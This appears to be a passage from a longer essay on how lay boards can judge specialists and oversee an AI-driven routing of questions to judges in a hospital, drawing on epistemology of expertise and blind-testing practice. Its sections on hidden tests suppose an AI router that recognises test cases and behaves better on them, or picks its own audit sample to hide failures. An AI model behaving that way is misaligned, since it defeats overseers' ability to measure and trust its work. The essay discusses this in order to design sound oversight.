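*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers one explanation for why pure moral deference looks suspicious, comparing it to deferring to an equal, which looks suspicious on any subject. McGrath sees nothing wrong with pure moral deference in principle, but she is concerned about how to identify the expert. Anyone can check a weather forecast by going outside, but when two moral philosophers disagree, a layperson has little except their own moral judgment to check them against. In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described this as the credentials problem, in which the people who need a moral expert are unable to recognise one.

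McGrath thinks moral questions differ from others only in degree here. If you have often come to share a friend's moral views after further thought, you have some reason to trust the friend the next time you disagree. She is less impressed by the philosopher Peter Singer's criteria for moral expertise, which include sound reasoning, knowledge of ethical theories and time to think. An attentive undergraduate could meet them, and professors who easily meet them still disagree with one another.

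Moral expertise also has defenders. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this duty sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. This is a good reason to defer once you know who the expert is, but it doesn't help you find one. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Philosophers have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and those surveyed disagree about what the expertise consists of.

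A more modest kind of expertise is easier to use. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes "strong" moral experts, who reliably know which moral position is correct, from "weak" ones, who can work out what follows from each position. He thinks philosophers are well suited to the second role. Suppose the hospital's board says only deaths matter. A philosopher could point out that the board would then have to approve a dose that prevents one death and leaves thousands of people permanently exhausted. The board might accept this or change its mind, but it doesn't have to trust the philosopher's moral judgment to see that the conclusion follows.

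An ethics committee may still need the power to make decisions. Keith Dowding argues that people should accept advice from such committees, but that the committees' authority doesn't rest on knowing better than others what is moral. McGrath likewise separates the authority of a physicist, who knows more, from that of an official, who gets to decide. She worries that people confuse the two and assume that a committee knows best because it has the final say. A hospital that gives a committee the power to set thresholds therefore has to justify who sits on it, and the members' expertise is a poor justification.

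### Letting informed citizens set the aims

Philip Kitcher, who used his model of the chemists to explain why a community should back more than one method, later asked who should decide what science is for. His answer, in books from 2001 and 2011, is an ideal he calls "well-ordered science". Richardson explains in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society* that Kitcher rejects both the idea that science is accountable only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", in which a majority of uninformed citizens decides.

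Kitcher instead imagines a discussion among people who represent all the affected points of view. They begin with different preferences and revise them as they learn about the possibilities and one another's needs. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, the 2001 version of this discussion covers how to divide resources among projects, which moral limits to place on research and how to apply the results. Science is well ordered if it pursues the aims that the participants would endorse after such a discussion.

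Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's own reasons nor the usual arguments for democracy justify this ideal. The ideal is also hard to apply, because the discussion it describes is imaginary and nobody can look up its conclusions. Real panels of citizens can only approximate that discussion, though they could also serve as a check on routers. Someone has to inform the panels, and a cardiologist who explains the drug to a panel can influence its values by choosing what to mention.

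Kitcher was writing about the aims of research for a whole society, but his idea applies fairly well to how much risk a hospital should accept. Patients can learn what an 85% chance of safety means without learning cardiology. Sometimes they don't need to agree on how much risk is acceptable. If each patient can choose between the new dose and the current treatment, the hospital can give them the probability and let them apply their own thresholds. A regulator who must approve or ban a drug for everyone can't do this.

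### Are people right about human values by definition?

Some researchers think this part of oversight will always need people, however capable AI becomes. Sophie Bridgers, who worked with Jain on the fact-checking experiments, defended this view in replies to an online commenter. She and her colleagues had written that people are more accurate than AI about human values by definition, because the values are theirs.

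The commenter disagreed, pointing out among other things that people's introspection is unreliable. Bridgers granted that people can be wrong about what their values imply, especially when rushed or poorly informed, but claimed that an AI's action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. She conceded that "accuracy" was misleading and suggested saying that humans are by definition the source of information about human values. The commenter agreed with that.

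They still disagreed about what to do with the source. Bridgers wanted to improve people's judgments through deliberation, a wider range of cultural backgrounds and help from AI. For example, carefully chosen people could answer questions about their values, an AI could turn the answers into a draft set of principles, and the same people could criticise the draft. The commenter thought this plan was doomed because people are inconsistent even in neutral conditions, and their conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and how someone frames the arguments. Snap judgments might also be part of what people value about being human. The commenter preferred that AI learn an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

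The commenter added that a committee is a physical system, so an AI that could predict its decisions accurately would make the meeting unnecessary. Real meetings might be worse than predictions, since someone could manipulate them. But people would have to hold some real meetings to check whether the predictions were accurate. McGrath's distinction between knowing and deciding also applies, because the hospital could learn from a perfect prediction what its patients would choose without the patients having made the decision.

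### Who words the question?

Someone has to write the oversight question before anyone can separate facts from values, and the wording can make a value judgment look technical. For example, a cardiologist might be asked whether side effects are minor, when whether constant tiredness is minor depends on what a patient wants to do with the day. It would be better to ask the cardiologist how many patients will be too tired to work, and to ask patients how much protection would make that risk worthwhile.

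The wording of the question can also decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the hospital treats a claim as established only above 90%, and the cardiologist thinks there is an 85% chance that the dose is safe. If the board asks whether anyone has established that the dose is safe, the answer is no, and the board rejects the dose. If the board asks whether anyone has established that the dose is unsafe, the answer is also no, and the board may approve the dose, even though the cardiologist's opinion is the same.

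The wording of a question can affect which field it goes to, and each field may bring its own assumptions. Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has a dose below which it does no harm. Research on radiation led scientists to assume the opposite about cancer, because a single damaged cell can start a tumour. Dioxin doesn't clearly fit either pattern, since it seems to promote cancers without causing the initial damage. Asking below what dose dioxin is harmless sounds like toxicology and presupposes that such a dose exists, while asking how much each dose adds to the risk of cancer leaves open the possibility that there is none.

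The rat study couldn't show whether any dose was harmless. With 50 rats in each group, it couldn't have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, which would mean 10,000 extra cases among a million people. Yet Douglas reports that countries that assumed a harmless dose set limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't, such as the United States.

Programs that match questions to judges by the questions' wording are especially easy to mislead in this way, and so is an AI that writes the questions itself. GPT-5-mini, for example, turned a case of manipulation into ten questions about gardening. The hospital could let patients and specialists from several fields propose questions about the AI's report before the router assigns any. A patient who heard that 20 people had missed the final visit might ask why they stopped coming. That question uses no statistical terms, so it would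 probably have reached the cardiologist.

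## Can a layperson tell which specialist to trust?

Even when the right question reaches a cardiologist, the hospital's board has to decide whether to believe the answer. Its members can't check the cardiology themselves, and a second cardiologist may disagree with the first. Philosophers have long argued about what could give a layperson good reason to believe one specialist over another.

### Is a specialist's word enough?

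Philosophers call what other people tell us "testimony". Non-reductionists hold that testimony is a basic source of justified belief, like sight or memory, so listeners can accept a claim without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people are entitled to believe what they hear and understand unless they have stronger reasons not to. Reductionists hold that listeners need positive reasons to accept a claim, which ultimately come from their own perception, memory and inference.

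A common worry about reductionism is that nobody has checked enough speakers to know that people are generally reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that young children may get good evidence of this, because adults mostly talk to them about things they can both see, such as a toy under the piano. But he doesn't try to settle the debate, because a general right to believe people is no help when two experts contradict each other, as when one cardiologist tells the board that the dose is safe and another says that it isn't.

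Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2017), thinks philosophers tend to rely on unusually easy cases, such as a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead. Patients and legal clients depend on someone who knows far more than they do and may gain from their trust. Guerrero argues that listeners in this position can't justifiably believe what they hear without investigating the speaker. A hospital would be in the same position if the company that sold it an AI also supplied the cardiologists who approve the AI's reports.

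### Judging experts by how they argue

Goldman asks whether laypeople can justifiably choose between rival experts without becoming experts themselves. He proposes five sources of evidence: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what meta-experts (people who know who is expert in a field) think, what interests and biases each expert has, and how often each has been right before. Levy accepts that these are the right things to look at, but objects that applying them well takes the expertise they were meant to replace.

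Most of what an expert says in an argument is "esoteric", in Goldman's term, meaning that laypeople can't tell whether it is true. When two cardiologists disagree, laypeople may still notice that one rebuts every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one. He puts less weight on speed and fluency, because a coached witness can have both.

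Levy replies that a well-prepared debater can always offer something that sounds like a rebuttal, and should seem more convincing than any real expert who debates badly. Guerrero adds that a good coach would train a witness to answer every challenge confidently, even when the witness has no real answer. Their objection seems right, and language models strengthen it because they can write a fluent reply to almost anything.

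The board can make better use of the experts' argument by starting from what they agree on, which is why Levy allows that judging an answer may take less expertise than producing one. Suppose two statisticians disagree about the trial in which 20 patients missed the final visit. Both accept that the recommended dose is better only if more than 8 of those patients improved, but one thinks this likely and the other doesn't. Even though the board can't settle the statistics, it can ask someone to phone the 20 patients and find out how many improved.

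### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman shows that it can be a mistake to believe whichever cardiologist has more colleagues on their side. Suppose a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but hearing from a thousand of them provides no more evidence than hearing from the guru alone.

His proof uses Bayes' rule, which says how much new evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. When experts X and Y both accept a claim, the board should multiply the odds by

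When two specialists, X and Y, both accept a claim, the strength of the evidence their agreement gives a layperson is the product of two ratios: [P(X accepts it, if true) / P(X accepts it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false)]. The first ratio compares how likely X is to accept the claim if it is true with how likely X is to accept it if it is false. The second makes the same comparison for Y's agreement with X. If Y is equally likely to agree with X either way, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

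Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before X endorses it, and X is right 80% of the time. The first fraction is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the claim is 80% likely to be true once X endorses it. The table shows how much Y's agreement adds.

| How often Y agrees with X | Second fraction | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independently right 80% of the time | 0.8/0.2 = 4 | 94% |
| 90% if the claim is true, 60% if it is false | 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 | 86% |
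| 90% whether it is true or false | 0.9/0.9 = 1 | 80% |
| Always | 1/1 = 1 | 80% |

A specialist's agreement with someone else's claim adds evidence only if the specialist is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This matters for oversight because the claim may come from an AI. If a cardiologist approves 95% of an AI's correct recommendations and 95% of its wrong ones, that approval gives the board no more reason to accept a recommendation than the AI's own record does, even if the cardiologist is distinguished.

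The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople could assume experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because experts in the same field often get their views from the same person. He concludes that a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group. For example, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, laypeople who knew how each side forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

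Levy objects that laypeople can't tell whether experts are independent enough. Scientists have to rely on one another, as when a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and the right amount of reliance varies by subfield. When critics accuse climate scientists of groupthink, only an insider can tell whether the charge is fair.

This is a serious problem for a citizen following a public controversy, but a hospital can do more. It can ask two cardiologists for their verdicts before either has seen the other's or the AI's. It can also give them past cases with known outcomes and count how often the second cardiologist agrees with the first when the first is wrong. Neither test requires knowledge of cardiology, though the second test needs cases that someone has already resolved.

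### Credentials and motives

Few laypeople know any meta-experts personally, so they usually rely on credentials. Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), argues that citizens can judge well this way. She ranks a doctorate above a first degree, and active research above a doctorate alone. She also tells citizens to look for signs of dishonesty and irresponsibility, such as misrepresenting opponents, avoiding peer review, or repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. She applies her criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could easily do the same.

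Yet Anderson also reports a gap between the scientific consensus and public opinion. According to Levy, she thinks people have reliable criteria but partisan division discourages their use. Levy thinks people on both sides already use them. In lasting disputes, both sides can point to impressive credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported campaigns that spread doubt about established science. A layperson who asks meta-experts which side to believe must still decide which meta-experts to trust.

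Credentials can also be out of date. Grundmann's survey *Experts* mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Some credentials mean little from the start. Guerrero describes professional ratings under which nearly everyone, or anyone who pays, counts as excellent.

A conflict of interest can be easier to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, but a board would still be right to treat a company-sponsored report with caution.

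Levy replies that everyone has interests. Climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, and a layperson has no good way to find out whether this distorts their work. Some conflicts of interest are also well hidden. The tobacco industry paid for sound research on rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes expertise to see why that money was more corrupting than a government grant. Guerrero similarly points out that disclosure often gives people only information they already have, such as that a mechanic earns money from repairs.

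Guerrero also separates the question of whether someone is an expert from whether they are saying what they believe. A cardiologist may have expertise or honesty without the other, so the board needs evidence of both past success and integrity. Evidence about integrity could include things such as whether the cardiologist has faked data, claimed expertise in other fields, or given opposite opinions to different paying clients. Guerrero suggests a public database of both kinds of record.

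### Judging experts by their results

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. A layperson today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps making such predictions correctly must have knowledge that other people lack. Repairs and cures can provide similar evidence, since a doctor who picks the right medicine from thousands is unlikely to be guessing. Once laypeople have identified a few experts in this way, they can also place some trust in people those experts have trained or recommend.

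Levy points out that some successes are easier to see than others. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the car stops properly, you know that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed new ones. The hospital has the same difficulty when a patient recovers on the recommended dose, since the patient might have recovered on a lower one. In public disputes, experts may not even agree on what happened. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, while others suggest that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

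Grundmann adds that track records work only in fields that make predictions laypeople can check, which excludes most of history, mathematics and philosophy.

Levy also argues that if a track record could settle a dispute, people would already have used it to do so. This is persuasive about climate change and similar controversies. But these are the cases left after the criteria have settled the easier ones, so they make the criteria look weaker than they are. Most oversight questions are new, and nobody has tried to settle them yet. A hospital that checks its judges' licences, interests and past results for the first time may well find some who should not be judging.

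### Extending trust instead of creating it

Levy concludes that laypeople use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust a cardiologist with a degree from one of them, while someone who trusts a television channel that rejects climate science will trust the experts it interviews. The second person may also check credentials carefully, but started from an unreliable source.

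Goldman hoped the criteria would show why one layperson's trust is better justified than another's. According to Levy, a layperson who tries to use them this way is doing something very like epistemic trespassing, because deciding whether experts are independent, or whether money has influenced them, requires a judgment about their field.

Johnny Brennan took a more hopeful view in a 2020 paper, which offered "reasons for (reserved) optimism". As Levy describes it, Brennan wants laypeople to examine how they judge experts so that they learn to choose better. Brennan admits that it can be hard to spot an expert who has strayed into another field, and gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Levy thinks this case is even harder, because climate science needs physicists, so knowing that Happer is a physicist doesn't show that he is outside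 his field.

Grundmann agrees that laypeople can't use agreement among experts until they know who the experts are. But he thinks they can know in general how scientists are selected, through training, competition and rewards for rigour. They can therefore treat working scientists as experts and believe what most of them agree on, unless they learn that the system has broken down, as it did in the Soviet Union when Lysenko's followers controlled genetics. Levy could accept much of this answer, since it still begins with trust in an institution, but Grundmann differs in thinking that laypeople have good reasons for that trust.

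Extending trust may be enough for a hospital whose board already relies on a sound medical licensing system, because checking licences will usually lead it to competent cardiologists. Levy's objection matters most when the board's initial trust is misplaced, for example if it relies entirely on the AI's vendor. The board could then check every judge's credentials and references carefully and still choose badly, because the vendor supplied them all.

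### Fields that only insiders can judge

How much a layperson can find out also depends on the field. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if outsiders can see whether it succeeds. Few people can assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but everyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the profession and its licences. In a "subtle" field, such as number theory or abstract painting, outsiders can't tell good work from bad.

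Some subtle fields have links to obvious ones. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, so a working reactor gives outsiders a reason to trust particle physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a "cognitive island", where only experts can recognise other experts. He thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. He also describes "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are hard to find or understand, as in high finance before the mortgage crash.

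People on a cognitive island can still benefit from advice if they already have some expertise. But those who most need correction are the least likely to find it. Someone with decent moral judgment may choose a good adviser, while a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose a bad one. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, in which people with bad judgment choose bad advisers, whose advice makes their judgment worse. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

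The dosing report raises questions that differ in how easily a layperson can tell which specialist to trust. Skill at coding is fairly easy to judge, because a layperson can see a program crash, though not every error causes a crash. It is harder to judge who is right about whether one dose works better than another, since the answer may take years and a large trial. Whether lower risk is worth constant tiredness may be a question where only an expert could recognize another expert, which is another reason to ask patients instead.

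Technology can also make a subtle field easier for outsiders to judge. A layperson can't follow a proof in number theory but can learn that several independent programs accepted the Lean version, once a mathematician has confirmed that its formal statement matches the theorem.

### How a public track record can mislead

Philosophers usually assume that track records would solve the problem if people could see and understand them. Huang tests this in *Track Records* with a simulation in which everyone can see a perfect record of everyone else's predictions. The simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads, choosing from six possible answers between 0% and 100%. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs, with varying amounts of error. They also predict each toss, and their average accuracy becomes their public record.

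In one version, the scientists rank one another by these records but form their beliefs only from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt part of the average opinion of the scientists with the best records. Some listen only to the top 5%, others to as many as half the group. Huang ran the simulation 600 times, for 100 rounds each. Scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average than those who relied on their own tosses. The most trusted scientists were also less reliably the most accurate.

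A specialist's early record is mostly luck. Suppose a hospital has ten cardiologists, one who is right 90% of the time and nine who are right 70% of the time. After five cases each, the best cardiologist has a 59% chance of a perfect record, but on average 1.5 of the other nine will also have one. A perfect record is therefore about two and a half times as likely to belong to one of the weaker cardiologists as to the best one.

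Longer records don't solve this in Huang's model, because by then the scientists have copied the lucky ones, and their opinions are too similar for anyone to tell from their records whom to trust. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and two scientists put the figure at 70% and 72%, it would take more than 8,000 tosses to tell reliably from their predictions which was right.

Huang tried two remedies. When scientists waited 50 rounds before listening to anyone, accuracy rose sharply once they began, and for a while the most trusted scientists were again the most accurate. Having half the scientists choose at random whom to listen to helped less, because some of them listened to poor judges. Waiting may be impossible when each result is expensive, and few people will willingly take advice from someone with a bad record.

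The model is simple, and its scientists never learn to change how many colleagues they listen to. Huang contrasts it with a model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which trust builds slowly through trial and error, and the group learns to rely on its best members. A hospital can also avoid part of the problem by scoring cardiologists on verdicts they gave before seeing anyone else's, because later discussion can't make those records look alike.

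### Is it easier to choose one router?

Instead of choosing specialists directly, the board could choose a router and let the router choose them. The router would then be claiming to be a meta-expert, and Levy doubts that there are any such people apart from the experts themselves. The philosopher David Coady, whom Huang quotes, thinks that experts can usually recognise other experts because they work closely together. This supports asking cardiologists about other cardiologists, but not relying on one manager to choose cardiologists, statisticians and programmers, since nobody works closely with all three professions as an insider.

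However, a router's results are easier to measure than a specialist's. Suppose 20 specialists each judge ten questions whose answers later become known. If each is right about 80% of the time, the standard error of a specialist's record is about 13 percentage points, too large to tell a good specialist from a mediocre one. The record of the router who assigned all 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points.

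That record reflects the quality of the available specialists as well as the router's skill. To separate the two, the board could assign some questions at random among the same specialists. If the specialists the router chooses are right 80% of the time and randomly chosen ones 70%, about 200 questions assigned each way would be enough to suggest that the difference isn't luck. A router can also have a good overall record despite poor results in one field. If its specialists are right on 85% of 180 cardiology questions but only 55% of 20 statistics questions, its overall record is 82%.

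Relying on one router also changes the risk. Suppose the board needs five specialists and has an 80% chance of choosing well each time it picks a specialist or a router. Suppose also that a good router picks only good specialists and a bad one picks only bad ones.

| | All five specialists are good | All five are bad |
|---|---|---|
| The board chooses each specialist | 33% | 0.03% |
| The board chooses one router | 80% | 20% |

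On average, one of the five specialists is bad whether a router chooses them all or each is chosen separately. The router is the better choice if a single bad specialist would ruin the decision, as can happen when each decides a different premise. Choosing separately is safer if the good specialists can catch a bad one's mistakes. A bad router is also harder to discover, because it selected the people who might expose it.

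The router's record does not cover questions that nobody asked. In the dosing report, every specialist answered correctly, so the router would have had a perfect score even though nobody asked the cardiologist about the missed visits.

### Could an AI be the router?

An AI has read something about every field, so it might seem well suited to judging which specialist to trust. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks when people should believe a reliable AI instead of their own judgment. On one view, which he calls AI preemptionism, the AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. If the AI is right more often than the user, mixing in the user's opinion can only reduce accuracy.

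Lange rejects this view because even a very reliable AI can overlook something its user knows, and its success may lead people to assume that it has considered everything. An AI may also give no reasons that users can examine, so users who replace their own reasons with its verdict are left with none. He prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's verdict is a strong reason that users weigh along with their own.

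In practice, the two views often lead to the same choice. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a board member only 60%, the board member should accept the AI's verdict on either view. On a yes-or-no question, the total evidence view makes a difference only if the board member has independent evidence that favours the other answer by more than nine to one.

Lange lists four circumstances in which users should withhold or reconsider their trust. The table applies them to an AI router.

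| Reason to withhold trust | Example | Could the board notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The question is outside the AI's tested field | A router tested on heart cases assigns a statistics question | Only if the board can tell the fields apart |
| The AI shows bias or repeats errors | It keeps choosing a fast but careless judge | Only if someone records the results |
| An equally reliable authority disagrees | Another router chooses a different judge | Yes, but the board may not know whether the other router is equally reliable |
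| The user knows something the AI probably missed | The chosen cardiologist works for the drug's maker | Yes |

Levy's objection applies again in the first three rows, where a board needs knowledge of the fields or outside records to know when to stop trusting the router. In the fourth row, laypeople can help because they may know a good deal about the people involved, even if they know nothing about cardiology.

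In 2025, Lange thought few AI systems met his standard, which requires that an AI stay accurate in its field, that its reliability be checked continually, and that users have a way to notice when something is wrong. Some medical imaging systems came close because they did one narrow task and had gone through clinical testing. AI systems have since become much more capable, but that alone doesn't provide these safeguards. A router also has a broader task than reading one type of scan, and general ability may not be enough for it, as Yang and colleagues found when they asked a general-purpose model to pick reviewers.

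One advantage of an AI router over a human is that the hospital can test it on thousands of past questions before using it and repeat the test whenever the software changes. The hospital should probably avoid a router that uses the same model as the AI that wrote the report, because the two may have the same blind spots. A model that failed to connect the missed visits with fainting when it wrote the dosing report could easily fail again when choosing who should judge the report.

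## How can laypeople oversee routing they cannot check?

A board that can't tell whether a cardiologist was the right choice can still decide how the router must work and what happens when it picks the wrong specialist. This takes less knowledge of cardiology than applying Goldman's criteria, because the board judges a procedure instead of a person.

Political theorists call this approach institutionalised distrust. The people who design a democracy assume that some officials will be incompetent or corrupt, so they add fixed terms, courts and a division of powers. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that these safeguards act as insurance for people who trust officials, which makes that trust more reasonable. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) applies the idea to the people who oversee AI.

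### Overseers who decide and overseers who review

Laux distinguishes overseers who can shape a decision from those who can only correct it afterwards. A doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis before treating a patient helps shape the decision. So does a developer who sets the score at which a bank's program rejects a card payment. Auditors and appeal bodies review decisions afterwards. At Meta, for example, moderators help decide whether a post stays up, and a separate Oversight Board can reverse the decision.

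A router shapes decisions even if it never reads the AI's report, because a different choice of judge might have led to a different verdict. A hospital board mostly reviews decisions, but it also helps shape them when it writes the routing rules. Shaping decisions and reviewing them require different skills. Laux suggests that someone auditing a hospital's AI may not need a full medical education but does need enough statistics to detect biased recommendations. Similarly, an auditor of routers needs to be able to tally which questions went to which judges and how often the verdicts proved correct.

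Both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives. Laux proposes six principles to guard against these failures, and the table applies them to a hospital's router.

| Principle | What the hospital could require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence, before anyone uses the router, that it chooses better judges than chance would | Someone has to decide what counts as better |
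| Periodic mandates | A new auditor every few years | New auditors know the system less well |
| Collective decisions | Three people who separately choose judges for the most dangerous questions | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
| Limited powers | A router that doesn't also write the questions, combine the verdicts or pick its own auditor | More people have to coordinate |
| Accountability before courts | A right for patients to complain, appeal and sue | Patients need records that show what went wrong |
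| Transparency | Public test results, and a statement of whether a human really made each choice | Laypeople have to be able to understand them |

It matters whether a group of overseers has three people or two. A draft of the EU's AI Act required two people to confirm some biometric identifications. Laux thinks a second person may guard against bad motives, but two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments.

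He expects all six principles to improve incentives but is less confident that they will improve competence, which rotating the auditors might even reduce. He has not measured these effects. His case for collective decisions relies partly on Hong and Page's claim about diverse groups, which Thompson's criticism weakens.

### Tests that a layperson can order

The board can also test the router. The board may need outside specialists to prepare some of the tests below, but it can interpret the results by counting.

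| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded questions: cases with reference answers, hidden among real ones | Wrong verdicts and questions sent to the wrong field | Failures on types of question that nobody thought to include |
| Secret duplicates: the same question sent twice, at different times or in different words | Choices that depend on wording, timing or luck | Mistakes the router makes every time |
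| Outside judges: a random sample of questions also goes to people the router didn't choose | Favouritism, and faults that the chosen judges overlooked | Faults that both sets of judges overlook |
| Routing rules published in advance | Exceptions made to reach a convenient judge | Bad rules that everyone follows |
| Appeals | Harm that someone notices and has a reason to report | Harm that nobody notices |

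Duplicates are especially useful when nobody knows the right answer. The board could ask the router who should judge "missing data from 20 patients", and a week later who should judge "20 people who stopped coming". If the first question goes to the statistician and the second to the cardiologist, the board learns that the router's choice depends on the wording, even if it can't tell which choice was right.

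Outside judges can reveal a router that favours careless or friendly specialists by rechecking a random sample of the AI outputs those specialists approved. Suppose 5% of the approved outputs contain a serious fault. A sample of 60 then has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty output. If the outside judges notice only 60% of such faults, their chance of finding one falls to 84%, and the board needs a sample of 99 to get back to 95%. The board must draw the sample itself, because a router that picks its own sample can leave out the cases that reflect badly on it.

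Published rules work best when they refer to facts a layperson can look up. A rule that excludes any judge who has taken money from the drug's maker in the past five years is much easier to check than one that calls for "the most suitable expert". If the router is a program that learns, the hospital can record which version made each choice. However, publishing the rules also helps a vendor word its reports so that they reach a lenient judge.

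Appeals tend to correct mistakes in one direction. A vendor will appeal when a judge wrongly rejects its AI's work but not when a judge wrongly approves it. Suppose there are 100 mistakes of each kind. If the vendor appeals every wrong rejection, patients appeal ten wrong approvals, and the appeal body always decides correctly, the hospital is left with no wrong rejections and 90 wrong approvals. Outside judges who review a random sample of approvals can find some of those 90.

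### Keeping the tests secret

A crime laboratory has shown that seeded tests are practical. Forensic analysts usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* points out that the results may therefore not reflect how the whole system performs. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began hiding tests among its real cases. By July 2018 it had submitted 317 fake blood-alcohol cases, 89 of them without alcohol and the others at five known concentrations.

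Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) said that analysts in five sections didn't know whether they were working on a real case or a test. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes how case managers stand between the analysts and whoever requests the work, so an analyst can't spot a test by noticing who sent it. According to a member of the laboratory's board, writing for Duke Law, the toxicology analysts knew that tests would make up 5% of their caseload, but not which cases were tests.

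*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 hidden tests across its sections from 2015 to 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

The firearms section's results show why a board should count inconclusive answers as well as wrong ones. Its examiners reported 570 determinations in hidden tests up to June 2021, and none was unsatisfactory. But in 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer, they called the evidence inconclusive. A router could also achieve a perfect record by choosing specialists who never give a definite answer.

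The Houston tests cover everything from the arrival of the evidence to the final report. A hospital that tested its oversight this way wouldn't know at first whether the router or the judge had caused a wrong verdict. It could find out by asking outside specialists to write down, before each test, which kinds of judge would be acceptable.

An AI router may be much better than Houston's analysts at recognising tests, because it can compare the format and wording of thousands of questions. To disguise its tests, the hospital could use real cases whose outcomes have only just become known, and send them through the same staff as all other questions. It could then have a second program try to sort the tests from the ordinary questions. If that program does better than chance, the router might also be able to tell them apart.

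### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the board hides 300 randomly chosen test questions in the router's work and all 300 verdicts are right. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%.

The board can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. This means a router with a higher failure rate would pass the whole test less than 5% of the time. After n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 3% for 100 tests and 0.1% for 3,000. With one failure in 300 tests, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

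Even a failure rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 failures in 10,000 questions. Tests also take time to accumulate. If the hospital handles 2,000 questions a year and 5% of them are tests, it needs three years to run 300 tests. If the vendor updates the router every six months, each version gets only 50 tests, which can support an upper limit of about 6% on the failure rate.

These limits assume that the router treats tests like any other question. If it recognises half of them and takes special care with those, only the other 150 clean results are evidence about its ordinary work, and the limit doubles to 2%. If it recognises them all, the clean results set no limit on its ordinary failure rate. If it recognises about one in 20, as Hund and colleagues found, the limit would barely change.

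The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose one question in 1,000 could reveal a fatal dose, and the router sends every such question to the wrong judge. A random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The board could test every question of this type instead, but a hospital with 10,000 questions a year would get only about ten. Even if the router sent all ten to the right judge, the board could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misroutes no more than 26% of such questions.

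The hospital can write extra test questions about fatal doses, but these will cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Nobody would have written a question about the connection between the missed visits and fainting before someone had noticed it.

When a question has no known answer, the hospital can test its judges by planting a fault. Nobody may know the best dose of a new drug, but a programmer can delete 20 patients' records from a copy of the trial data and see whether any judge notices. Because the programmer knows about the fault, the board can check the judges' answers on whether the analysis is faulty. The test can't show whether they would recognise the best dose.

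### Checking a verdict before it counts

Scientific peer review also depends on verdicts that nobody can fully check at the time. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, classified ten criteria from 13 sets of reviewer instructions. They found that reviewers can check fairly reliably whether a paper reports everything it should, and can partly check five other criteria, including technical correctness. The remaining four (novelty, importance, clarity and suitability for the venue) have no reliable reference answer.

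Wang and colleagues therefore propose limiting the influence of any unchecked verdict, whoever gives it. The reviewer who writes a criticism shouldn't also decide how much it counts. Someone else first checks whether the evidence supports it, whether the reviewer understood the paper, and whether the problem is serious enough to affect the decision. The criticism stays open to challenge, and if it influences a decision but later turns out to be poorly supported, that is recorded.

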